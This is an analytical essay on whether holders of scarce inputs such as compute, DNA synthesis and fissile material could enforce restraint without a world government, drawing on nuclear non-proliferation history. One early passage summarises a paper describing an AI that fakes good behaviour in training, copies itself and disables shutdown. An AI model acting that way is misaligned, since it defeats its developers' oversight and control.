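# Controlling Scarce Inputs to Enforce Restraint Without a World Government

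## The idea of enforcing restraint through a scarce input

Some activities depend on a material or machine that only a few parties can supply. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that nobody can build a bomb without some kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and that making either one is hard and costly. Governments that want to limit the spread of the bomb can therefore concentrate on these rare materials and worry less about the physics, which is in textbooks.

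A chokepoint is an input that an activity requires and that so few parties can supply that they are able to withhold it. The states or firms that can supply it are holders, and anyone who depends on them for it is an outsider. The question is whether holders could use chokepoints to secure restraint. Restraint here means that a party refrains from a step that is irreversible or could be catastrophic, either by choice or because it lacks the means. If holders could secure it, humanity might avoid certain mistakes without first creating a world government, a single authority able to make and enforce rules for everyone.

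### The long reflection

The most ambitious use for such restraint is the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity avoids irreversible steps while it works out what to aim for. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill described it in interviews in 2018, and *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the main passages. MacAskill points out that people in the past were confident of views that now look abominable. Aristotle, who spent much of his life on ethics, defended slavery because he thought some people could not have good things without it. People today are probably making moral mistakes that are just as serious. A civilization that spread to the stars would take its mistakes along, so MacAskill proposes that it first reduce the risk of extinction to nearly zero and then spend a very long time working out what is valuable. He imagines perhaps ten billion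 people debating for ten thousand years. If humanity lasts for billions of years, he argues, that is like a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord made the long reflection the middle stage of a plan for humanity. It follows "existential security", a state in which the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low, and precedes whatever humanity then decides to do with its future. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* records proposed lengths ranging from centuries (Ord) to perhaps a million years (MacAskill). Ord compares the period to the Renaissance. Life would continue, and he asks only that people be sufficiently confident of the broad shape of their aims before each "bold and potentially irreversible action". MichaelA also reads the proposal as letting people do minor things and things they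 were already very confident about.

This narrow reading matters because controlling a scarce input can only stop particular acts. Much irreversible change comes from many small choices in the same direction, which add up within decades to something nobody could realistically undo. These changes have no single input that someone could control to stop them, so a period of reflection that tried to prevent them too would need control over daily life. People also may not reason better about values when they are under no pressure. But even someone who wants only a ten-year pause before one dangerous step needs a way to enforce it.

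One of the three obvious candidates for restraint is building unrestricted superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, with no firm limits on what it can do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought, describes how a system whose goals conflicted with those of its makers might fake good behaviour in training, copy itself and disable the means of shutting it down. Obedient systems pose a different problem. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell a very capable AI to find out what is right and then do it, since that would close off the options that reflection is meant to keep open.

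Another step is to send out self-replicating probes. *Space governance*, from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, describes these as small spacecraft that would build settlements and more probes from stored plans, and that would be hard to call back. The remaining step is to make permanent claims on space resources. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so whoever took the rest first could come to dominate everyone else without fighting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this with Russia, which used a temporary military advantage to enlarge its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still draws power from the land. Existing law would do little to prevent such claims. The biggest space powers stayed out of the 1979 Moon Agreement, which set demanding rules on resources, and 80,000 Hours notes that the United States has provided for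 private property rights in space since 2015.

### One defector, and the singleton

A commenter under MichaelA's post asked how anyone would prevent steps like these, since a single actor could take them. The commenter supposed that a totalitarian world government could do so, but that presumably nobody intended that. MichaelA replied that he did not think anyone had a detailed answer, and that humanity would probably need to find some decent answers just to survive long enough for a reflection to begin.

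Suppose that twenty states or firms can launch self-replicating probes, and that each independently has a 99 per cent chance of holding back in any given year. The chance that all twenty hold back for one year is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. For a century it is 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. With three capable parties, the chance for a century is still only about 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real states do not decide independently. They watch each other, which can help, but can also make a government launch when it would rather wait, because it expects a rival to launch. Bostrom describes weapons that create this incentive, since every state would be better off if none used them but each has strong reason to strike first.

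Bostrom calls the arrangement that would remove the problem a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world government, a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code whose followers favoured each other until everyone else found it in their interest to join. Bostrom argues that any of these could solve global coordination problems, including arms races and a race to colonize space that would burn up resources everyone might have shared. An effective singleton would be strong enough to stop a party that tried to launch probes early.

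Bostrom also gives the main reason to fear a singleton. When a state turns bad or adopts a ruinous economic system, its neighbours may overtake or invade it, some of its people may leave, and the example of better societies may encourage reform. A bad singleton has no neighbours to check it in these ways, and it might last indefinitely if surveillance and similar technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. Bostrom still thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, and he leaves open whether it would be good.

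*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* objects that if humanity needs a global government or hegemon to make itself safe, it must make a momentous and perhaps irreversible political decision before doing the reflection that should have informed it. Ord shares part of this worry. He guesses that the bare minimum of binding international constraints needed to prevent actors in one or two countries from jeopardizing everyone's future would be better than a politically uniform world with a single point of control.

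### Denying the means

Controlling a chokepoint is an attempt to reach something like that minimum. A few parties would control an input that every route to the forbidden step requires, and would refuse to supply it for that step. They would not need to tax outsiders, govern them or know what they say in private. For cases where the means of destruction are everywhere, Bostrom sketches a world in which everybody wears a camera and microphone and officers review suspicious behaviour. Holders of a chokepoint could instead watch only the input and the people who use it. This differs from a singleton in degree, though, because a group of holders that acted as one body and could defeat every attempt to get round it would already have much of what the definition requires.

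The method also depends on luck. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might ban glassmaking and seize batteries, but glass fragments and hidden stocks would remain for a long time, and civilization cannot give up metal. He concludes that restricting materials is a great way to mitigate some threats but useless when the ingredients are already too widespread.

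One of his policy suggestions illustrates how denial differs from other ways of stopping people. He proposes having a small number of closely monitored providers make DNA to order, rather than letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. Suppose three firms do this for the whole world, and a researcher wants the genetic material of a deadly virus.

The researcher's government could threaten a long prison sentence for anyone who makes such a virus. A researcher who values his freedom and expects the police to catch him would give up the plan, but the threat would not deter one who does not care what happens to him. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it, and he judges deterrence inadequate against them even if the police caught every culprit. Punishment also comes too late for irreversible steps, since imprisoning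 someone who has launched a probe does not bring the probe back.

The government could instead try to persuade the researcher to sign a pledge, or to agree that nobody should make the virus. Consent is the best outcome where it works, but it has to work on nearly everyone who has the means. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from an easy means of mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilization. The number could be one or many thousands, and each order of magnitude seems roughly as likely as the next. Halving the group shrinks it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans three to six orders, that is a tenth to a twentieth of the range, which matches his figures.

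The three firms could instead decline the order. Without the DNA, the researcher can't make the virus, whether or not he fears punishment or agrees with the restriction. The firms must still fill ordinary orders, because DNA is dual-use, meaning that it has both permitted and restricted uses. Denial fails if the researcher can build a synthesizer at home or if one of the firms sells to him. It also still depends on consent and punishment, since someone has to get the firms to agree and penalize any that breaks the agreement. The method appeals mainly because an agreement among three suppliers is much easier to reach and check than one among everybody who might ever place an order.

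The firms could also use their position for profit. Suppose they refuse every order, harmless or not, unless the customer pays ten times the usual fee or hands over a share of its patents. They are then using refusal to get better terms on sales they want to make. A holder that seeks restraint wants to block dangerous sales whatever the customer offers, and has no reason to demand extra for harmless ones. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, because both begin with a refusal, and a holder may drift from seeking restraint to seeking profit. That drift undermines restraint, because customers who are overcharged for harmless orders will look for another supplier, which could then fill dangerous orders as well.

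### Outsiders and holders

Whether holders can restrain outsiders depends largely on facts about the input, such as whether every route to the forbidden step requires it and how long an outsider would need to find a replacement. What restrains the holders themselves is a separate, political question. When the three firms refuse the researcher, their refusal does not stop them from making the virus themselves. In the nuclear case, only nine states have the weapon by Bostrom's count, which suggests some success with outsiders, yet the world's arsenals reached 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War. In the example with invented numbers, control over outsiders might reduce the capable parties from twenty to three, but a 95 per cent chance of failure within a century would remain, all of it from those three.

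Dividing control of a scarce input among more holders makes it less likely that one of them will dominate, but it also adds parties that might sell to an outsider. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a country or company with a temporary lead could secure rare-earth minerals or semiconductor materials early and make it practically impossible for anyone to catch up. It recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent power from concentrating.

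Advanced AI makes some of the dangerous steps possible and could bring them closer together in time. Superintelligence is one of those steps, and 80,000 Hours considers it reasonable to expect very powerful AI before any wide settlement of space, which looks very difficult without automated engineering. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it is more likely than not that a century's worth of technological progress will happen within a decade. Probes and industry in space, which might have seemed generations away, could then become practical within a few years of each other.

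AI may also end the scarcity that control depends on. The same paper expects AI and robots to build factories that build further factories, without waiting for human labour. It also discusses atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed way of making products by placing atoms or molecules under programmed control, which could in principle print semiconductors and much else. An outsider with such tools would have little need for those who hold the scarce input. Even before then, faster research would shorten the time a chokepoint lasts. If research ran ten times faster, a substitute that would have taken an outsider fifty years to develop would take five. The officials who have to notice the attempt, agree on what it means and respond would still be working at close to their present speed.

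## What makes a scarce input an effective chokepoint

Scarcity alone does not make an input useful for restraint. AI depends on data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies compute as a practical point of control because of four properties. Compute is detectable (governments can find it when someone gathers a lot of it), excludable (its owners can keep others from using it) and quantifiable (anyone can measure it), and its supply is concentrated, with very few firms able to make the most advanced chips.

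Holders can stop a determined outsider only if four more conditions are met. The forbidden step must require the input. Outsiders must need a long time to get around the holders, and they must not already have much of the input stockpiled. The holders must also be able to refuse dangerous uses while still supplying permitted ones. Sastry and colleagues discuss most of these conditions too, but do not count them among the properties of compute.

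### Necessity and the four properties of compute

An input is necessary if every route to the forbidden step requires it. Highly enriched uranium is not necessary for a bomb, because plutonium can be used instead. Large amounts of compute are not necessary for some AI capabilities either. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2 in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. The system predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, but training it took fewer than 10²³ operations, roughly a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. A compute limit low enough to stop a dangerous model of that size would also stop many harmless ones. Necessity also depends partly on the price of substitutes. The economist Mancur Olson argued that countries at war can usually find substitutes for materials they had thought essential, and a state that badly wants to take a forbidden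 step may be willing to pay ten times as much for them.

Detectability means that holders can notice when someone makes, moves or uses the input without permission. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 leading 2023 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and its cooling and power equipment are usually visible in satellite images. They warn that an owner could hide such a cluster underground or inside another industrial building, and that finding the building does not reveal what its computers are doing. A culture of dangerous bacteria is much harder to find because the bacteria are microscopic and grow in ordinary equipment.

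A scarce input is also a more effective chokepoint if it can be detected early. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), about 300 sensor stations around the world can pick up the sound waves and airborne particles from a nuclear test. But a state that tests a bomb already has one, so holders who want to prevent that have to detect the input well before the test.

An algorithm lacks excludability. Once it is public, anyone can easily copy it, and no one can take the copies back. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and Sastry and colleagues cite that failure as typical. A chip, by contrast, can do only one party's work at a time, and whoever has it can unplug it.

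Holders who allow small amounts of an input also need to measure it, so that they can say how much is too much. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants, uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. According to the preface to Krass's book on verification, written at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, certainty is unobtainable, and the question is what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. Inspectors can answer that roughly for plutonium, but they could hardly do so for scientific talent, because the usual measures, such as citation counts, favour older researchers and differ between fields.

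Oil is an example of an input without concentrated supply. Farrell and Newman (2019) note in *Weaponised interdependence* that the international oil market has no single point of control, because a buyer whom one country refuses can turn to others. Sastry and colleagues think concentration strengthens the other three properties. An inspector can find, count and withhold the output of one factory more easily than the output of a hundred.

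They rate the inputs to AI, and the trained model that results, as follows.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

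These are judgements, not measurements, of how compute compares with other inputs to AI. They do not establish that compute can be controlled well enough to stop any particular actor.

### Telling permitted uses from forbidden ones

Most useful inputs are dual-use, so their holders need a way to separate the uses. Fermenters are very poor chokepoints by this standard. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that the same vessel can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

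In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that some dual-use technologies resist arms control more than others, depending on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how widely the technology has spread through armed forces and the economy. If the two uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to catch cheating. If the technology is also widespread, close inspection exposes military and commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement, so hardly any state will accept it.

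Among the 24 weapons-related technologies that Vaynman and Volpe examined, rockets became easier to control over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, and Moscow rejected the inspections that Washington wanted. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still left from well-known launch centres. American intelligence could now tell them apart, and the two governments agreed on limits without inspections. Space technology became harder to control. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, and armies and businesses both came to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

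The same nuclear plants can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside to tell which. But these plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so a government reveals relatively little by letting inspectors in.

The study is suggestive, but it relies on its own coding of the cases, and many of the failures have other possible causes. For instance, relations between the superpowers collapsed at the end of 1979, during the anti-satellite talks. War on the Rocks makes a similar point about the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing body of inspectors. Fermenters are part of the reason it has none, but negotiators also disagreed over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

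Vaynman and Volpe also left out components such as microprocessors, which are closer to the inputs a holder might withhold. They expected most of these to be hard to distinguish and widely spread. That is less damaging to a chokepoint than to a treaty, because holders can stop selling without the outsider's consent. But holders who can't tell a vaccine maker from a weapons maker must supply both or refuse both. Refusing both harms many innocent customers, who then have a reason to pay for a rival source.

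How well a scarce input works as a chokepoint depends partly on how its holders organize supply. Bostrom's DNA providers could check each order because they kept the synthesis machines and sold only the product. If they had sold the machines, they would have had to guess what each buyer intended to do with them over the following years.

### Bypass time and the response margin

A firm can have a monopoly on an input and still have almost no power to restrain anyone if others can quickly start making the input. Suppose one firm makes every bolt of a certain pattern because it is the cheapest producer. If it stops selling, a machine shop can copy the bolt within weeks.

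A bypass is any way of doing without the holders. An outsider might build a rival source, find a substitute, draw on a stockpile, smuggle the input or learn to need less of it. Bypass time is how long this takes once the outsider starts. It can be long because the technology is difficult, as with the machines that print advanced chips, which took decades to develop, or because many users would have to switch at once. A bank could in principle replace SWIFT, the system through which banks send each other payment instructions, but the other banks would have to switch too, and by 2016 some 11,000 institutions used SWIFT.

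Control holds only while the time that holders need to detect a bypass, plus the time they need to respond, is shorter than the bypass time. The difference is the response margin:

response margin = bypass time − (detection time + response time)

If a rival plant takes six years to build, and the holders find it after two years and need one more to stop it, their margin is 6 − (2 + 1), or three years. If automation cuts construction to one year and nothing else changes, the margin is 1 − (2 + 1), or minus two years. The plant will have been running for one year when the holders find it and for two years when they stop it. Better intelligence alone cannot create a positive margin. Even if the holders found the plant on the first day, the year they need to stop it would leave no margin.

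In practice detection is partly luck. Suppose inspectors search once in the middle of every year, with an even chance of finding the plant each time, and stopping construction still takes a year once they find it. If construction takes six years, five searches come early enough to help, and the chance that all five miss the plant is about 3 per cent. If it takes three years, only two searches come early enough, and the chance that both miss rises to 25 per cent. If it takes one year, no search comes early enough.

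An outsider can also choose among routes, and the quickest is not always the most dangerous. If smuggling would take eight years but the holders would not notice it until six months before the end, their margin on that route would be minus six months, too late to stop it. The six-year plant would be ready two years sooner, but they could find it in time to stop it.

Nuclear policy already uses a condition of this kind. Under the U.S. Code, officials deciding whether to let another country extract plutonium from used reactor fuel must give most weight to whether the United States would have "timely warning" of any diversion, well before that country could make a bomb. *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (Greenberg, 2019) describes the systematic dismantling of this standard between 1978 and 1996, when the United States gave certain trading partners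 its consent years in advance. The holder of a scarce input can evidently give up its margin of warning for the sake of good relations, even if the technology has not changed.

The IAEA's version is weaker in one respect. The agency estimates a "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an earlier guideline that detection time should roughly match conversion time. Inspectors who only just met that goal would discover the theft at about the time the parts were ready. Governments would then have to respond in the time it took to assemble the weapon.

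Control often breaks down at the response to a violation. In "After Detection — What?", a 1961 article quoted in the Foreign Service Journal (2009), the strategist Fred Iklé argued that what counts is the political and military consequences of a detected violation. In a Deep Cuts working paper on arms control, Ifft calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. Holders will overestimate their margin if they base their response time on how fast an inspector can file a report rather than on how long governments argue about it.

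### Stocks and falling requirements

Refusing future deliveries does not affect the material an outsider already has, and that material can greatly shorten the path to a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a state would need 3 to 12 months to make bomb parts from uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, 1 to 3 months from plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, and 7 to 10 days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal. These figures assume that the state has already built the necessary facilities and tested its methods. This is a sensible assumption for inspectors because an outsider can do much of the preparation before it does anything recognizably forbidden.

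A stockpile is less of a problem when the activity uses up the input and needs constant resupply. An army that runs out of fuel has to go back to its supplier. A stockpile is a bigger problem when the activity is an irreversible step, because an outsider may need the input only once.

When an outsider needs less of an input, its existing stock goes further, so controls can delay it less even if the holders enforce them just as strictly. An outsider that needs 1,000 units, has 100 and can smuggle in 100 a year will have enough in nine years. If a better design cuts the requirement to 500 units, it will have enough in four years. If the requirement falls to 100 units, it already has enough. Heim and colleagues note that AI developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute.

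### Watching and withholding

Farrell and Newman distinguish two kinds of power that a state can gain by controlling a central point in a network. It can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, and it can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. They write about networks that carry money and information, but the distinction also applies to material inputs.

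SWIFT let the United States and its allies gather information on other countries and cut them off, as long as the allies agreed with each other. The internet mainly let the United States gather information. When Farrell and Newman wrote, about 97 per cent of intercontinental traffic passed through some 300 cables, and American intelligence agencies collected data from technology companies and from the points where cables came ashore. They could do this even when allies objected. But the government had no legal means to make American internet companies cut other countries off, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests better anyway.

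An input may work well for observation but badly for denial for other reasons too. An agency that sees only half of an outsider's purchases may still learn what the outsider is building, but blocking half of them may achieve very little if the outsider can buy what it needs elsewhere. Observation does not interfere with permitted uses, so it matters less that the holder cannot distinguish them from forbidden ones. An outsider also may not know that it is being watched, whereas it always knows when a supplier has refused to sell to it.

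Refusing access to a scarce input gives outsiders a reason to develop alternatives. Before the First World War, when Britain controlled most of the world's undersea telegraph cables, Germany tried to develop wireless communication. Farrell and Newman think something similar happened after the United States decided in 2018 to cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, which seems to have led Beijing to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. They expect that the more a state exploits its control of a chokepoint, the more others will try to isolate themselves or build alternatives. If the others succeed, the state can no longer watch them or cut them off.

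An input that is useful only for observation can still make another chokepoint more effective by shortening detection time. If payment records had revealed the six-year plant after one year instead of two, the holders' margin would have grown from three years to four, but someone would still have needed a way to stop the plant.

### Whether one failure is fatal

Some weaknesses in a chokepoint can be offset. Holders who are slow to notice a bypass may still succeed if they act quickly, or if the bypass takes decades. If many countries can supply the input, they may still be able to agree on whom to refuse, although each additional member is another government to persuade and another possible seller. Difficulty in measuring the input matters less if the holders ban it outright, because then they only need to find it, but they can't ban an input that hospitals or power stations need.

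Other failures cannot be fixed within the method. If an outsider can take the forbidden step without the input, the holders gain nothing by accounting for every gram of it. A published algorithm cannot be withheld, however early the holders learn that someone is using it. They also cannot stop an outsider who already has enough of the input for one attempt, since an irreversible step has to succeed only once. Adding up an input's scores and comparing totals would therefore be a mistake. A trained AI model scores high on concentration in Sastry and colleagues' table, because few companies can make the best ones, but a single stolen copy could make that concentration useless for control.

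Poor separability lies in between. Holders can sell a finished product instead of the input, or require inspections as a condition of supply. The nuclear case suggests that states will accept this when the technology is specialized enough. But these measures are expensive and reduce goodwill, and holders may decide that the control is not worth it.

The criteria tend to fail together. If production spreads from one country to ten, supply becomes less concentrated, illicit sales become harder to spot, refusals to sell are less likely to hold, and the next outsider has more people to learn from. An input that seems to meet every criterion can therefore quickly become a poor chokepoint after one change in how people make it.

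How much a failure matters depends on what the holders want. To prevent a step permanently, they would have to keep every route to it closed, including routes nobody has thought of yet. A ten-year pause is much easier. If every bypass takes at least twelve years and no outsider has started one, the pause may hold even if the holders never detect or stop an attempt. They would have to count those twelve years from when outsiders first feared a refusal, which may be well before the first refusal.

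## Fissile material as the model case

Governments have tried to control fissile material for nuclear weapons since 1944, so it has a longer record than most other chokepoints. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom's nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split further nuclei.

### Why the material is hard to make

Uranium from a mine cannot explode. Only 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, according to the physicist John Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. The two are almost identical chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their difference in mass, which is 1.27 per cent according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. Most power reactors use uranium with about 5 per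 cent uranium-235. Uranium with 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched, and weapon designers prefer more than 90 per cent.

The other route begins in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then extracts the plutonium from the used fuel, which is intensely radioactive. Holdren considers this technology more demanding and dangerous than enrichment, and harder to hide. By either route, a state needs specialized plants and several years of work before it has a weapon to test.

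The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the amount of material at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, and for highly enriched uranium it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, according to the table reproduced by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that these amounts allow for losses in manufacture and so are not the least a bomb requires, as is commonly believed. They also help determine how often inspectors visit. The US Department of Energy uses half the IAEA's figure for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore points out that a chronically underfunded agency can't easily propose that to its members.

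Partly enriched uranium is much closer to bomb material than its percentage suggests. Natural uranium has about 142 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 5 per cent enrichment the ratio is 19 to 1, and at 60 per cent it is 2 to 3. Most of the separation is therefore done by the time the uranium is fit for a power station. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, which depend on the concentrations in the starting material, the product and the waste, but not on the type of machine. The table gives Holdren's figures for one kilogram of uranium enriched to 93 per cent. Its last column assumes a plant that would take a year to produce that kilogram from natural uranium.

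| Starting material | Units of work left | Share of work already done | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7 per cent) | 202 | None | 12 months |
| Reactor fuel (5 per cent) | 58 | 71 per cent | About 3½ months |
| 60 per cent uranium | 5.3 | 97 per cent | About 10 days |

Suppose inspectors and governments together need four months to notice the work and stop it. Their response margin is eight months if the outsider starts from natural uranium. They are about two weeks too late if it starts from reactor fuel, and more than three months too late if it starts from 60 per cent uranium. These times cover only the enrichment. Holdren cites estimates of a month to a year for making a weapon once the material is ready. NTI's *Nuclear 101* also expresses doubt that governments would base real policy on such calculations. But however a government reaches the decision to build a bomb,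 a large stock limits what holders can do about it.

Civil nuclear power makes enrichment harder to limit because it needs far more of it than a weapons programme does. By Holdren's figures, a plant that fuels one large reactor could instead enrich enough uranium for more than a dozen bombs a year. Before the strikes of 2025, Iran's centrifuges could not have fuelled its one power reactor, but they could have enriched enough uranium for several bombs a year. Any limit that allows a useful civil enrichment industry therefore leaves enough capacity for a small arsenal, so holders have to inspect the plants or persuade countries to buy their fuel abroad.

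### The attempt to corner uranium ore

The United States and Britain first tried to control the ore. In 1944 they set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up uranium and thorium, metals from which reactors can make fissile material. The most important mine was in the Belgian Congo. In correspondence the State Department published as *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs*, Belgium agreed to a contract for ore containing 3.44 million pounds (about 1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide. According to the Nuclear Museum, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had tens of millions of dollars for such purchases in his personal bank account to avoid questions from Congress.

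The campaign seemed to have worked. In a secret letter of December 1945, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*, Groves (1945) estimated that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97 per cent of the output of the countries then producing uranium. But he wrote that complete control of the world's resources was impossible. The group controlled only 35 per cent of the large, low-grade deposits that a state could develop in ten years or more if it ignored the cost, and Russia and Argentina had the rest.

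He also assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. The Congo contract alone covered well over ten times that amount. A few mines that no one would have opened for profit could supply one bomb project, so an outsider did not have to compete with the Trust for a share of the market.

American officials nevertheless expected their advantage to last. In minutes that the State Department also published, someone remarks that developing the low-grade Soviet deposits would take a revolution in extraction technique. Groves added that he had no evidence of high-grade ore in the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union could also get ore from its neighbours. According to the Historical Association, the Red Army occupied the Jáchymov uranium mines in Czechoslovakia in August 1945, after Hiroshima. More ore lay across the border in the Soviet zone of Germany.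 Stalin also had prospectors search Central Asia. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in August 1949.

Uranium was less rare than it had seemed. The historian Michael Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that few people had looked for it because industry had used it mainly for a yellow pigment. The monopoly still slowed the Soviet project, and Gordin counts the uranium shortage among the main causes of delay. It is hard to say how much time the monopoly gained, because spies were speeding the project up at the same time.

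Groves's estimates of the bypass time in the autumn of 1945 ranged from 5 to 20 years, but the Soviet Union took four. Physicists who knew fewer secrets made better guesses. Gordin argues that Groves correctly judged industry to be the main obstacle but did not expect Stalin to force an entire economy towards the bomb while his people went without. Holders who estimate bypass time from the expense will overestimate it if the outsider's ruler does not care about the expense.

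### From international ownership to safeguards

In January 1946, while the United States was still the only country with atomic weapons, its government appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, advised by a panel under David Lilienthal, to find a way to control atomic energy. The State Department published their plan as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would take over the dangerous activities, including uranium mining and enrichment, and leave the safe ones to nations.

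The panel did not think inspection could work by itself. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in passages reproduced by the Atomic Archive, argues that no inspectorate could police the rivalry between nations if each could lawfully build plants capable of making bomb material. International ownership would remove the problem of telling permitted uses from forbidden ones. An inspector who found a nationally owned enrichment plant would not have to work out what its owner intended, because the plant itself would be a violation.

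Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. It added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto, and it let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons before agreeing on controls. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own work while its rival still had an arsenal, while Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm without being able to check what the Soviet Union was doing. Neither side accepted the other's order. An authority that owned mines in every country and could punish a great power would also have been close to a singleton for one industry.

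The system that eventually emerged left the dangerous plants under national control. The IAEA opened in 1957 to promote civil nuclear energy and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1970. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In return they get access to civil technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament. A member may enrich uranium and accumulate it if it declares the material and uses it peacefully. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

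The inspections, known as safeguards, work like an audit. A state declares its material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and check the books. An audit can't reveal a plant that the state has not declared, so in 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. By 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had both the protocol and full safeguards in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

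The treaty did not settle what suppliers could sell. India exposed this gap in May 1974, when it set off a nuclear explosion using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, the main exporters began to meet in London. They included the Soviet Union, which, like the United States, did not want new nuclear powers. Their arrangement became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. Under its 1978 guidelines, members were to demand safeguards on what they sold and be sparing in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 1992 the members added controls on a long list of dual-use equipment and agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states that accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

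No treaty binds the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to its rules. In 2008 they exempted India from the requirement for full safeguards, largely because the United States wanted closer relations with it. India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's formation, could then buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons.

### The record since 1963

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations. Four nations had nuclear weapons at the time, and nine have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

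Kennedy's warning is a poor baseline, though, because he was arguing for a test ban and describing what might happen if such efforts failed. The states that showed some interest are a better baseline. By the usual counts, about thirty have at least explored a nuclear weapon and ten have built one. Some gave up very early, and the controls had little to do with that. The states that persisted are better evidence of how controls fail.

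When Pakistan could not buy a complete plant for making fissile material, it bought parts. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco, went home in 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. France abandoned the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan in 1978 under American pressure. But export rules covered complete plants better than parts, and European firms sold Pakistan many of the parts it needed. Pakistan tested its first bombs in 1998, about a decade after it became able to build them.

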